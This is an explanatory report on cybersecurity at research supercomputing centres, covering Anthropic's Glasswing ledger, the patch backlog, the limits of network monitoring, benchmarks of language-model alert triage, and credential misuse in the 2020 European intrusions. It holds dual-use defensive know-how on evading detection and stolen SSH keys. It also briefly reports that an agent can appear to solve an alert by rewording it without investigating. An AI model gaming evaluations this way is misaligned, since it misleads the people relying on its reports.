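Flaws in widely used software take longer to fix, because an outside developer has to write a patch before anyone can install it. The best public record comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic reports some of the flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, and lists them in a public ledger. These flaws were found in code, without testing anyone's network, but research machines run a lot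 of open-source software.

The security company VulnCheck analysed the ledger as it stood on 2 November 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the counts:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| All findings claimed | 37,966 |
| Entries in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
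| Of these, not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The number of repairs is probably higher than 217. Anthropic (2026) counted 629 patched flaws on the same date, out of 5,087 reported to 680 projects. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every flaw that was patched after the report, whether or not the maintainer replied. Only 217 of those also had the status "fixed" in the ledger. Maintainers had therefore repaired about 12 per cent of the reported flaws by Anthropic's count and about 4 per cent by VulnCheck's.

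Whether patching is improving also depends on the measure. On 22 May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patched ones, according to a message on the security site Openwall (2026). By November, the patched share had doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 entries marked as fixed between early September and early November. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an interest in the argument, but Anthropic's own figures also show a growing backlog.

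### Why repairs fall behind

People still check most findings before anyone acts on them. By October, Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, and the company had reviewed about 6,000 of them by hand. It sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything, leaving them to do the checking.

Unchecked reports can create a lot of work for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck counted, he had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet decided on the other nine. Anthropic, by contrast, gives a valid-finding rate of 94.2 per cent. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that this rate covers only findings that outside security firms have reviewed, and counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix as real. Those firms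 had reviewed about 17 per cent of all findings. Curl is only one project, so its results can't establish the rate for the unreviewed findings.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to design patches, according to a passage reposted by longform.social. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* commits the company to trying to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many findings.

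Repairs can move faster when the organisation that finds the flaws also controls the systems. *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports repairs the company made to its own systems. A research facility can change its own passwords, permissions and firewall rules, but it must wait for others to repair most of its software. It also has far fewer engineers than an AI company.

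CERT-EU built a set of testing agents that also draft a patch for each confirmed flaw and submit it for review. Someone must still check that the patch works and breaks nothing else, and CERT-EU says this checking remains labour-intensive even when discovery is fast.

### Outages linked to hurried patching

A rushed repair can itself cause damage. In mid-November 2026, a series of failures hit companies and US government agencies. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists an email outage that affected Microsoft users in more than 70 countries, the longest nationwide halt to US flights since 2001, and problems at several banks, at Apple and on a classified NSA network.

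Experts quoted in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) linked the outages to the large number of patches for flaws that AI tools had found. Microsoft alone fixed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The experts warned that rushed patches can fail because they change core parts of a system.

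The link is harder to establish for any single outage. The Straits Times also reports that US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching sometimes causes short-term disruptions, but he was speaking about patching in general. According to Kuo, the affected companies and agencies attributed the outages to ordinary causes, such as a router, a network upgrade or a software release. Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, stresses that the outages weren't attacks.

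None of these cases involved a supercomputer, but a faulty update to one could stop hundreds of jobs at once, and operators rarely have a full-scale copy on which to test the update first.

### Does finding flaws help if repairs are slow?

Many supercomputers can install updates only occasionally. Bath's Balena cluster did so about once a year. If a facility installs repairs every U days and discovers a flaw at a random point in that cycle, the repair comes U/2 days later on average. Adding this to the earlier formula for the wait until discovery gives the mean time that a new flaw stays open:

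T(1/p − 1/2) + U/2

As before, T is the number of days between tests, p is the chance that one test finds the flaw, and the tests are independent. The table uses p = 0.5 and assumes a repair is ready by the next update.

| Tests | Updates | Mean wait for discovery | Mean wait for repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Yearly | 548 days | 183 days | 730 days |
| Weekly | Yearly | 10.5 days | 183 days | 193 days |
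| Daily | Yearly | 1.5 days | 183 days | 184 days |
| Weekly | Quarterly | 10.5 days | 46 days | 56 days |

Weekly testing cuts the total by almost three quarters even if updates remain yearly. Once tests are weekly, moving to daily tests cuts only nine more days, whereas moving to quarterly updates cuts 137. A facility that already tests every week would therefore do better to use its next hour of staff time on repairs. Testing helps mainly with flaws that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as local configuration errors. A routine update may repair a known software flaw whether or not an agent has found it.

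Staff can also protect a system before they repair it. While a patch is pending, CERT-EU recommends temporarily limiting access, separating parts of the network and adding monitoring rules. On a supercomputer, administrators might switch off a vulnerable web portal or make a management device reachable only from the management zone. They can do either without restarting the compute nodes, but only if they know where the flaw is.

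Attackers may already know about the flaws an agent finds. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that attackers now exploit newly disclosed flaws an average of seven days before a patch appears, compared with 63 days after disclosure in 2018. That average can include only exploited flaws, and most flaws are never exploited. VulnCheck found reports of attacks on two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. A small team can therefore leave many findings for the next update and focus on those an outsider could reach. An agent can help the team choose by testing whether a flaw is exploitable on a given machine.

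The strongest argument against faster discovery is that it puts machines that are slow to install updates at greater risk. When a developer publishes a patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out what the flaw was, which makes it easier to exploit on any cluster that hasn't installed the update. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days, down from 90. A cluster updated once a year could spend months running software with publicly known flaws, relying on temporary protections until the next update.

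## What can AI monitoring of network traffic detect?

Facilities also monitor their networks for intruders, because a flaw can go unrepaired for months and an intruder with a stolen password may not need one. The older methods are rules, which flag known patterns of attack, and statistical models, which flag unusual activity. Language models are newer and mostly investigate alerts from the older methods.

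| Layer | What it reads | What it produces | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Network traffic and connection records | An alert that names the matching rule | Scanning, password guessing, known malware | New methods, stolen accounts, small data thefts |
| Statistical models | The same records, or other measurements such as power use | A score for how unusual an event is | Sudden changes, such as a very large outgoing transfer | Slow intrusions that resemble normal work |
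| Language models | Alerts, and logs that the agent chooses to search | A decision to close the alert or pass it to a person, with reasons | Attacks that left traces in several logs | Attacks that raised no alert or left few records |

### Rules for known attacks

A rule-based monitor reads a copy of the traffic on a network. Zeek, a widely used open-source monitor, turns that traffic into records of which machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged. Software compares the records with a list of rules and raises an alert when one matches. A rule might match any machine that tries to contact hundreds of others within a few seconds, which is typical of scanning.

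Encryption hides the contents of a connection from detection rules, but not the addresses, timing or amount of data. Parts of the opening exchange, in which two machines agree on how to encrypt, are often readable too. A rule can therefore still flag an outdated form of encryption or a burst of failed logins. It can't recognise a stolen file or a malicious command inside the encrypted connection.

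The best public evidence on how rules perform at a research facility comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois, which has thousands of servers, more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115.6 million alerts that Zeek raised there between 2018 and 2022, and compared them with the centre's reports on 11 successful attacks from the same years.

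| What the intruder did | Attacks | Revealed by network alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned other machines | 3 | 3 |
| Stole credentials or data | 2 | 0 |
| Sent spam or phishing messages | 2 | 1 |
| Mined cryptocurrency | 2 | 1 |
| Made outgoing SSH connections | 1 | 1 |
| Used the centre's network to flood another target | 1 | 1 |

The alerts revealed seven of the 11 attacks, and the centre learned of the other four from account owners or other outside sources. Rules worked well on noisy activity such as scanning but failed when an intruder took only a few credentials or meeting notes, or sent a small number of phishing emails.

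The two mining cases show how detection rules improve after a failure. In the earlier case, an intruder took over a user's account and installed mining programs without triggering an alert. The security team then wrote rules to detect mining, and an alert later exposed someone mining Bitcoin from an internal account.

Seven of the 11 attacks began with a real user's account. Network rules have trouble with these attacks because NCSA, like many research facilities, runs an open network that outside researchers can reach from anywhere. A login from another country is ordinary there, whereas a company might block it at the firewall.

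Even when rules reveal an attack, they may do so late. In November 2021, an intruder entered an NCSA database server at 3:42 in the morning through an account that had no password. The entry raised no alert. Two minutes later the server began scanning outside machines, which set off the first of about 1,100 alerts. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11. Yang and colleagues point out that an intruder who had stayed quiet after getting in would have been hard to detect. The intruder's address had scanned the centre on five days about a month earlier. Each scan raised an alert, but none stood out enough to attract attention.

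### Why most alerts are not intrusions

Between December 2020 and July 2022, Zeek raised 14.4 million alerts at NCSA, or about 25,000 a day. Yang and colleagues worked with the centre's analysts to find out why:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The harmless alerts had many causes. Security companies that the centre had hired to test its network set off 2.7 million of them. Another 2.5 million recorded faults in the logging system. About 1.4 million came from external web domains hosted on the centre's own machines, which is normal in a joint research project but can also indicate a compromised server. Some researchers' programs for collecting web pages looked like scanners. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a test scanner that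 a member of the security team had set up without documenting it.

An automatic system blocked the sources of the clearest attacks and handled 45 per cent of the alerts. That still left almost 13,800 alerts a day, or about 1,500 for each team member.

*Ruling the Unruly* (2025) examined the detection rules of a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems. Rules that matched a general feature of attacks caused significantly more work than specific ones, although security staff believe that general rules catch more. Rules that didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones also added to the workload.

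The volume of data can also make intrusions harder to trace. To limit the number of scanning alerts, Zeek combines many of them into one and omits the list of machines the intruder scanned. Yang and colleagues had to recover those lists from the connection records, which are so large that NCSA deletes them after two years. Investigators who discover a slow intrusion later than that may be unable to trace its beginning.

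### Statistical models of normal behaviour

A statistical monitor learns what normal activity looks like from past records and scores new activity by how far it departs from that pattern. For each machine, it might track the number of connections, the amount of data sent and the hours of use. Because it doesn't need a description of the attack, it can in principle catch new attack methods and the misuse of real accounts.

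Monitoring can also use timing to detect compromised machines, which often contact the intruder's server at regular intervals to fetch instructions. This regularity is visible even if the traffic is encrypted. Yang and colleagues applied a test for regular timing to attackers whose connections NCSA had blocked. They estimated that software controlled about 66 per cent of the attackers with at least five connections. Most of that traffic was scanning, so the result doesn't show how well the test would detect a remotely controlled machine inside the network. Plenty of harmless software also connects at regular intervals, for example to check for updates.

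Slow intrusions are hard to detect at this layer too, because an intruder who copies a little data each day may stay within the normal range. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) adds that an attacker could gradually train a self-learning monitor to treat hostile activity as normal.

Statistics can also help rank alerts. Yang and colleagues gave each NCSA machine a daily score based on how rare its alerts were. The three successful attacks for which they had enough data all stood out. This is promising, but the researchers already knew which machines the intruders had attacked, and three cases are too few to establish a detection rate.

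In a much larger test on a corporate network, Roelofs (2024) combined the weak signals in alerts at an organisation with more than 50,000 employees. The resulting model found all 592 known attacks, with two false alarms. A company's traffic is usually more uniform than that of an open research network, so a supercomputing centre shouldn't expect the same result without testing the method on its own alerts.

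### Power and job records

Cryptocurrency mining needs a lot of computing power but little network traffic, so a facility may learn more from watching the machine itself. The scheduler records who ran each job and the name of the program. The name is weak evidence of what the program does, because users can choose it and many keep the default that the compiler gives every program.

In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert (2020) tried to identify programs from the electricity they use. They put one sensor on the power supply of a rack of 36 computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and ran standard scientific test programs about 50 times each. They then trained a statistical model to recognize each program's pattern of power use from features of two-second stretches of the signal. This approach requires no software on the computers and doesn't slow them down.

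When one program ran at a time, the model identified six of the ten programs well, three of them perfectly. Of the other four, it missed one 97 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent of its reports of another were wrong. Accuracy fell when the researchers combined recordings to imitate several programs running at once, and false identifications increased faster than misses.

Copos and Peisert did not test mining software or a user who was trying to hide. Their model can identify only programs it has learned, so it could flag a miner only as an unfamiliar program. They cite figures showing that 10 to 50 programs make up 60 to 80 per cent of the work at many supercomputing centres. The remaining 20 to 40 per cent would also look unfamiliar, and nearly all of it is presumably legitimate research. Power data would therefore be more useful for deciding which jobs to examine than for deciding which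 to stop. Staff could compare a job with the programs the user listed when applying for computing time.

### Why laboratory accuracy often fails on live networks

Researchers have reported high accuracy for statistical monitors for decades, yet Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, observed that few organisations used them. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding something new. Traffic also varies so much that unusual events are common on a healthy network, and each error either takes a person's time to investigate or lets an intruder through.

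*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 papers on machine learning in security and found several methodological flaws in every one. Common flaws included unrepresentative data and testing only in the laboratory, and poor experiments made the results look better than they were.

The NCSA alerts show one reason such data can mislead. Most public test sets label traffic as either "benign" or "attack", and their attacks are simulated and packed into a short period. On the real network, three quarters of alerts came from failed attacks or harmless activity that matched a rule. Yang and colleagues warn that a model trained to treat these as attacks will produce even more irrelevant alerts. Training it to treat them as normal would require it to ignore behaviour that looks much like an intrusion. Yang and colleagues recommend testing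 monitors on data in which only about one event in 10,000 belongs to a successful attack.

### The base-rate problem

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Axelsson explains this with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because healthy people who wrongly test positive far outnumber those who have the disease.

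For a monitor, let π be the share of events that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alerts that are real is then:

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a research network produces 10 million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its monitor flags 99 per cent of the malicious events and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. An agent then triages the alerts, keeping 95 per cent of the real ones and 1 per cent of the false ones.

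| | Malicious events | Harmless events | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All events | 10 | 9,999,990 | 0.0001% |
| After the monitor | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| After triage | 9.4 | about 100 | 8.6% |

Triage makes the alerts far more manageable, although more than nine in ten of those left are still false. It also discards some real attacks, which lowers the combined detection rate to 94 per cent. Halving the monitor's false-alarm rate would nearly double the share of remaining alerts that are real, to about 16 per cent, while raising its detection rate to 100 per cent would hardly change that share.

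The calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so that the agent's 95 and 1 per cent rates hold for the events that the monitor flags. This assumption is optimistic if both use the same records, because the agent may also misclassify a harmless event that is strange enough to trigger the monitor. If the agent kept 10 per cent of the false alerts, about 1,000 would remain each day and fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts would be real.

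Axelsson's example was a small site with two intrusions and a million log records a day, where each intrusion affected ten records. Even a monitor that detected every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be real. Axelsson cites research on industrial plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm that is wrong half the time.

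The real figures at NCSA were even less favourable than those in the worked example. Only 1,114 of the 14.4 million alerts belonged to successful attacks, and 1,101 of those came from the database intrusion of November 2021. Two other attacks accounted for the remaining 13 alerts in 19 months.

### How well do language models triage alerts?

Agents are attractive for triage mainly because they can examine an alert within seconds, even at night. At NCSA, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but staff discovered most attacks during the working day, especially between 8 and 10 a.m.

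A triage agent starts with one alert and searches the logs for related activity. If the alert is about a login, the agent might look for earlier failed attempts or connections from the same address. It then closes the alert or passes it to a person. Wrongly closing an alert is usually worse than passing on a harmless one, because a closed alert may never be looked at again.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested this process on 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording of a company-style network under attack. The attack produced 225 of these alerts, and the rest were harmless. Five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, missed between 40 and 70 per cent of the attack alerts. The simplest design, which made a few searches and decided in one pass, did best.

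The records of the investigations revealed two main weaknesses:

- **Empty searches.** The agents often treated a search that found nothing as evidence that nothing was wrong. One design closed 99 per cent of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30 per cent when at least one search succeeded.
- **Self-review.** Asking an agent to check its own decision made matters worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions on review and spoiled 79 right ones. Another corrected 25 and spoiled 132.

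Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among three agents. One gathers evidence and commits to a conclusion, a second challenges that conclusion without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a third makes the final decision. AIDA may close an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3 per cent of attack alerts and passed on about 1 per cent of harmless ones, which is close to the rates for the triage stage in the worked example.

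In one case, the first agent recommended reporting seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes. The second pointed out that no attempts had failed and that all the logins came from one internal address, as they would if a mail program kept reconnecting. The third agent closed the alert, and the logins were in fact harmless. AIDA reversed 31 mistaken conclusions in this way and never overturned a correct one.

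However, the test was easier than it appears from these figures. Two web-server rules accounted for 220 of the 225 attack alerts and for none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2 per cent of attack alerts and raised no false alarms, beating AIDA. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means the results provide little evidence of how well AIDA detects attacks that look like normal activity. AIDA missed all three alerts from one kind of scanning. Based on the published counts, these appear to have been the only attack alerts from a rule that checks the opening exchange of an encrypted connection. The same rule also matched 273 harmless connections.

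The debate between agents may also matter less than the instructions. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the evidence-gathering agent alone caught 50, the same number as the full system. It passed on five harmless alerts, compared with one for the full system, but this difference could be due to chance. It also processed less than a fifth as much text as the full system.

On a second recording, which included password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and forwarded only two of 317 harmless ones. Both recordings belong to the same family of datasets, so a live network remains the more important test.

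### Investigating a whole incident

After deciding that an alert matters, staff still need to find out how the intruder got in, which machines are affected and what data was taken. At NCSA, this work took an average of 53 days per attack.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 25 incidents from training exercises for junior analysts. The models received files such as recorded traffic and copies of a computer's memory, along with 229 questions about what had happened. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did best. It correctly answered an average of 82 per cent of the questions per incident, but it answered every question correctly in only eight incidents. An early mistake often led to wrong answers later. For example, a model that failed to extract a malicious file from the traffic could not then analyse it.

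Success also depended on the type of activity:

| Activity | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and other reconnaissance | 100% | 90% |
| Data theft | 83% | 92% |
| Remote control | 76% | 64% |
| Theft of credentials | 64% | 86% |
| Attempts to avoid detection | 74% | 74% |

Each row is based on only 11 to 39 questions, so small differences mean little. Both models are from 2025, and current models would probably do better because progress has been fast. GPT-4o, from 2024, answered 58 per cent of the questions in an average incident, while GPT-5 answered 81 per cent.

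Jajodia and colleagues also tested triage. GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but half of those alerts were real attacks, a far higher share than on any working network. Across this test and a smaller one, it correctly dismissed all 80 false alerts. With a sample of only 80, the true error rate could still be up to about 3.7 per cent. In the worked example, that rate would leave about 370 false alerts a day instead of 100.

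Some published tests are too small to guide a decision. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that a triage agent got a perfect score on six artificial alerts, while fixed rules missed one attack.

An agent can also reach the right answer by rewording the alert, without investigating anything. *SIR-Bench* (2026) addresses this with 794 test cases based on 129 patterns of real incidents in cloud systems. An agent gets credit only for concrete evidence that was not in the alert. A facility trying out a product could apply the same standard by checking what evidence each report adds to the alert that prompted it.

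None of these tests used a research network. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed 274 papers on security and AI agents and found that researchers work mostly with text and code, and much less with recorded network traffic. An agent that is good at reading written logs may therefore be less capable with raw traffic, which research facilities produce in large amounts.

### What triage might cost a supercomputing centre

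After automatic blocking, NCSA had almost 13,800 alerts a day. If AIDA performed as well there as in its main test, it would pass on about 160 false alerts a day, or 18 per team member, compared with 1,500 alerts each without it. Each investigation took 13 seconds and cost 11 cents with GPT-4.1, so investigating every alert would cost about $1,500 a day, or $550,000 a year.

A centre with its own processors could avoid most of that fee by running a model locally, which would also keep sensitive logs inside the facility. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1 in a test of AIDA on 300 alerts. The choice of model matters, though, because two much larger downloadable models did considerably worse.

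Even 160 false alerts a day is a lot when real intrusions are so rare. At that rate, there would be about 93,000 false alerts over the 19 months in which NCSA recorded three successful attacks. Grouping related alerts would help. For example, the database intrusion produced 1,101 alerts, but a person needed to look at that server only once.

Better triage would not have caught the four NCSA attacks that the network alerts missed, because an agent that waits for an alert would have had nothing to investigate. To find such attacks, an agent would have to search the logs without waiting for an alert, or use other telemetry, such as records of logins and keys.

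## What can the use of keys and credentials reveal?

An intruder with a stolen credential can look like a legitimate user to a network monitor, but each login still leaves a record that staff or a security agent can compare with the account owner's normal activity. What they can learn depends on the type of credential and what the system logs when someone uses it.

### How keys, tokens and certificates work

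The two files of an SSH key are mathematically linked. At login, the researcher's laptop uses the private key to sign a message unique to that connection, and the remote machine checks the signature with the public key. The private key never crosses the network, so nobody can steal it by recording traffic. But anyone who copies the private key file can log in as the researcher on every machine that holds the matching public key. If the file is encrypted with a passphrase, a thief needs the passphrase too.

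An access token is a string of characters that a login service issues after checking someone's identity. A program presents the token with each request, so the user doesn't have to log in again. Many tokens allow only certain actions, such as reading one data store. Most expire, but until then a token usually works for whoever holds it. Kerberos, a login system common in large organisations, can tie its tokens to the user's network address so that a copy won't work from another address. According to NIST's *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)* (2015), sites must switch this protection off if their firewalls translate users' addresses.

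A signing key proves that a login service's messages are genuine. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2019), in *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication*, describe how researchers use their university accounts to log in to a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory:

1. The supercomputer's web portal sends the researcher's browser to the university's login page.
2. The university checks the researcher's identity and returns a signed message that identifies the person.
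3. The portal checks the signature and opens the matching local account.

A thief with the university's signing key could forge a valid login message for any of its users. The portal would record an ordinary login, but the university would have no matching record, so staff could find the forgery by comparing the two logs.

SSH certificates also rely on a signing key. A central authority uses this key to sign a user's public key and an expiry date, and every machine that trusts the authority accepts the user's key until that date.

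### What a login record contains

An SSH server writes a line of text for each login. Since version 6.3, the widely used OpenSSH software has included the key's fingerprint in that line by default, as Tucker confirmed in *sshd accepted fingerprint logging* (2013). The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the public key, and staff can use it to follow one key across many machines. For a certificate, OpenSSH also records its identifier and the authority that signed it. Version 7.9 added the certificate's own fingerprint, according to LWN's *OpenSSH 7.9 released* (2018).

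| Field | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Whose permissions the session has | Who is using them |
| Key fingerprint | Which key opened the session | Whether someone copied the private key, and whether it had a passphrase |
| Source | The address that connected | Whether the user was there, or an intruder was relaying the connection |
| Destination | The machine that accepted the login | Where the user went next, if that was another institution |
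| Time | When the session began | Whether the owner was at work |
| Action | A successful or failed login | Usually, which commands followed and which files the user copied |

The record of a key's use looks the same whether the owner, a thief or an AI agent working for the owner used it. An organisation also can't easily list the people who might have used the key. NIST found that many organisations didn't know how many SSH keys gave access to their systems or who held copies, and that some large organisations had hundreds of thousands or even millions of keys for automated access alone.

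Logs are also hard to search. An SSH server can report a failed login in several phrases, and a search for only one of them misses the rest. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs*, Luo, Piet and Wagner (2026) built a tool called Sieve that gives a language model a question in plain English and examples of the log's formats. The model writes a short program, which then searches the whole log. One such question is which users logged in from two addresses within 60 seconds.

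*Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (2025) tested Sieve on 133 questions about five kinds of log. On complex questions, Sieve's average error rate was 10 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for scripts of the kind an analyst might write in under ten minutes. It did no better than the scripts on simple searches. A security agent could use the same approach to follow a suspicious key, which is one of the paper's example searches. At an error rate of 10 per cent, staff would still need to check the program before relying on an empty result.

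### The 2020 attacks on European supercomputers

In May 2020, intruders used stolen SSH credentials to break into supercomputers in Germany, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and elsewhere. Furnass (2020), in *Securely accessing remote Linux machines*, reported that they were thought at the time to have taken unencrypted private keys from researchers with accounts at several sites. SSH keeps a list of the machines a user has visited, and many users keep a second file with the account names and keys for reaching them. Davenport, who led Bath's response, calls these two files "the answer to a villain's prayer" because an intruder can use them to find where a stolen key might work.

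The Bath team concluded that the intruders had reached its Balena cluster from other centres where Balena users had accounts. There was strong evidence that the attack had begun in Germany, and it probably entered the UK through ARCHER in Edinburgh.

The Jülich centre in Germany warned the German branch of the supercomputer manufacturer Cray, which warned Cray's UK branch, which warned ARCHER. Bath first heard at 11:23 p.m. on Monday 11 May, when its supercomputer manager forwarded an email with a vague subject line about "issues" at ARCHER. The response team formed 14 hours later. Regional centres did not share everything they knew, and Davenport thinks universities without links to one were much worse off than Bath.

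On Tuesday afternoon, Bath's security manager identified an account with onward access to the Balena cluster. The team blocked outgoing connections that evening. On Wednesday, Davenport discovered that a filter was marking the team's incident emails as spam. The system administrator decided at 2:40 p.m. that intruders had compromised Balena, and it was offline within the hour.

Late that night, another site reported that its own intruder had gained full administrator access and left behind what was probably a tool for altering log files. Login records kept only on a machine compromised this way are unreliable, so a facility needs to send copies elsewhere as they are written.

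Bath made people who had used Balena between 3 and 15 May change their main university passwords, in case the intruders had installed a program to record them. The team had no evidence of such a program but could not rule one out. Standard practice would have been to reset every password at the university, but Davenport decided against it on the Friday, three days before students were due to start online exams.

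Balena came back online on 22 May, after nine days. The team still didn't know how the intruders had gained administrator access, so it couldn't be sure that its updates would prevent them from doing so again. The security company Cado attributed this step to a Linux flaw catalogued in 2019, according to Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks*. Davenport, writing in 2026, says that people without access to classified information still don't know the method.

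At least a dozen organisations disabled systems, many of which had been prioritising Covid-19 research. ARCHER and five clusters in the German state of Baden-Württemberg closed on 11 May. Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers* lists later incidents at Jülich, which shut down three machines, and at centres in Munich, Dresden, Freiburg and Switzerland. ARCHER kept running jobs already in the queue, but nobody could log in or submit new ones. HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020) show that by 26 May, most of the systems run by several UK national services had been down.

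### Was cryptocurrency mining the motive?

The evidence for mining came mainly from the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure (EGI), a federation of research data centres. The team said a malicious group was moving between academic sites to use their processors for mining. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this analysis covered two "potentially related" incidents. In one case, the mining ran only at night to avoid detection. On 20 May, EGI (2020) said mining software was present "in some instances" and reported no evidence that its own data centres were affected.

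Others suspected espionage. Unnamed sources told The Register that hostile states might want ARCHER's research, including work on the coronavirus, according to Vumetric's *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER hit with SSH-nixing cyber attack* (2020). Davenport and some colleagues also doubted the mining explanation and thought the mining might be camouflage. Bath found no evidence to show whether the intruders had taken data.

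Mining software is direct evidence of what intruders did at some sites, but two incidents can't establish the motive at a dozen organisations. The case for espionage is weaker, because it is based on the value of the research and not on any known theft. Login records couldn't distinguish between the two motives, since an intruder who wanted to mine and one who wanted to spy would leave the same trace when they logged in.

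### Patterns that suggest a stolen credential

| Pattern | How a theft could cause it | A harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| New source | The thief connects from another machine | Travel or a new laptop |
| New destination | The thief tries machines the owner rarely uses | A new project or repair work |
| One key on several accounts | An intruder has added a public key to other people's accounts | An administrator with several accounts |
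| Sudden spread across machines | The thief tries the key everywhere | A script that starts a job on many nodes |
| Use of a dormant credential | The thief picks an account whose owner won't notice | A researcher returning to an old project |
| Use of a decoy credential | The intruder finds it while searching for keys | An authorised test or a staff mistake |

A key that opens several accounts deserves attention even if nobody has stolen it. NIST warns that an intruder or employee can add a public key to an account as a hidden way back in, and that the key may go unnoticed for years. The University of Sheffield prohibits users from putting their own keys in colleagues' accounts, so finding the same key in two users' accounts there would at least reveal a breach of the rules.

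Slow misuse is harder to detect. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) proposes comparing many features of a login with the account's history, so that several small differences can together suggest misuse even if none is suspicious alone. The paper leaves open whether this works in practice and how many alerts it would produce.

Decoy credentials avoid much of this difficulty. They have no legitimate use, and staff leave them where an intruder might look. For example, staff can leave a private key in an unused account, install the matching public key on an isolated account with no useful permissions, and set an alarm for any login with that key's fingerprint. Since no researcher needs the key, almost every use is an intrusion, an authorised test or a mistake.

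A decoy key works only if the intruder finds and tries it. It would miss a thief who copies a real key from a researcher's laptop and uses only that. It may also miss an intruder who tries the decoy at another institution, as the 2020 intruders might have done. Facilities could detect such attempts by sharing their decoys' fingerprints, which can't be used to log in.

### Why two warning signs may mean only a 1% chance

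Apart from decoys, the patterns in the table are common in harmless use. *Graph link prediction in computer networks using Poisson matrix factorisation* (2020) found that many new links between users and computers formed every day during normal operation of a network at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States.

Suppose that one login in 100,000 uses a stolen credential. A new source appears in 90 per cent of thefts and 2 per cent of harmless logins, so it is 45 times likelier under theft. A new destination appears in 92 per cent of thefts and 4 per cent of harmless logins, so it is 23 times likelier. If the two signs are independent, staff can multiply these ratios by the initial odds:

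(1 / 99,999) × 45 × 23 ≈ 0.01035

Odds of 0.01035 to 1 equal a probability of 1.02 per cent. As with the network alerts in the previous section, harmless events outnumber the real ones even after both filters. The table gives the counts for a million logins, without the assumption of independence in the last row.

| Logins | Thefts | Harmless | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
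| New source | 9 | about 20,000 | 0.045% |
| New source and new destination, independent | 8.3 | about 800 | 1.0% |
| New source and new destination, linked by travel | 8.3 | about 8,000 | 0.1% |

The two signs are independent if a harmless login from a new source is no more likely than any other harmless login to go to a new destination. This may not hold when researchers travel. A physicist visiting another laboratory may connect from its network for the first time and, on the same day, start using a machine there for a joint project. If 40 per cent of harmless logins from new sources also go to new destinations, instead of 4 per cent, the chance of theft falls to about 0.1 per cent. Multiplying the ratios as if the signs were independent would overstate that chance tenfold.

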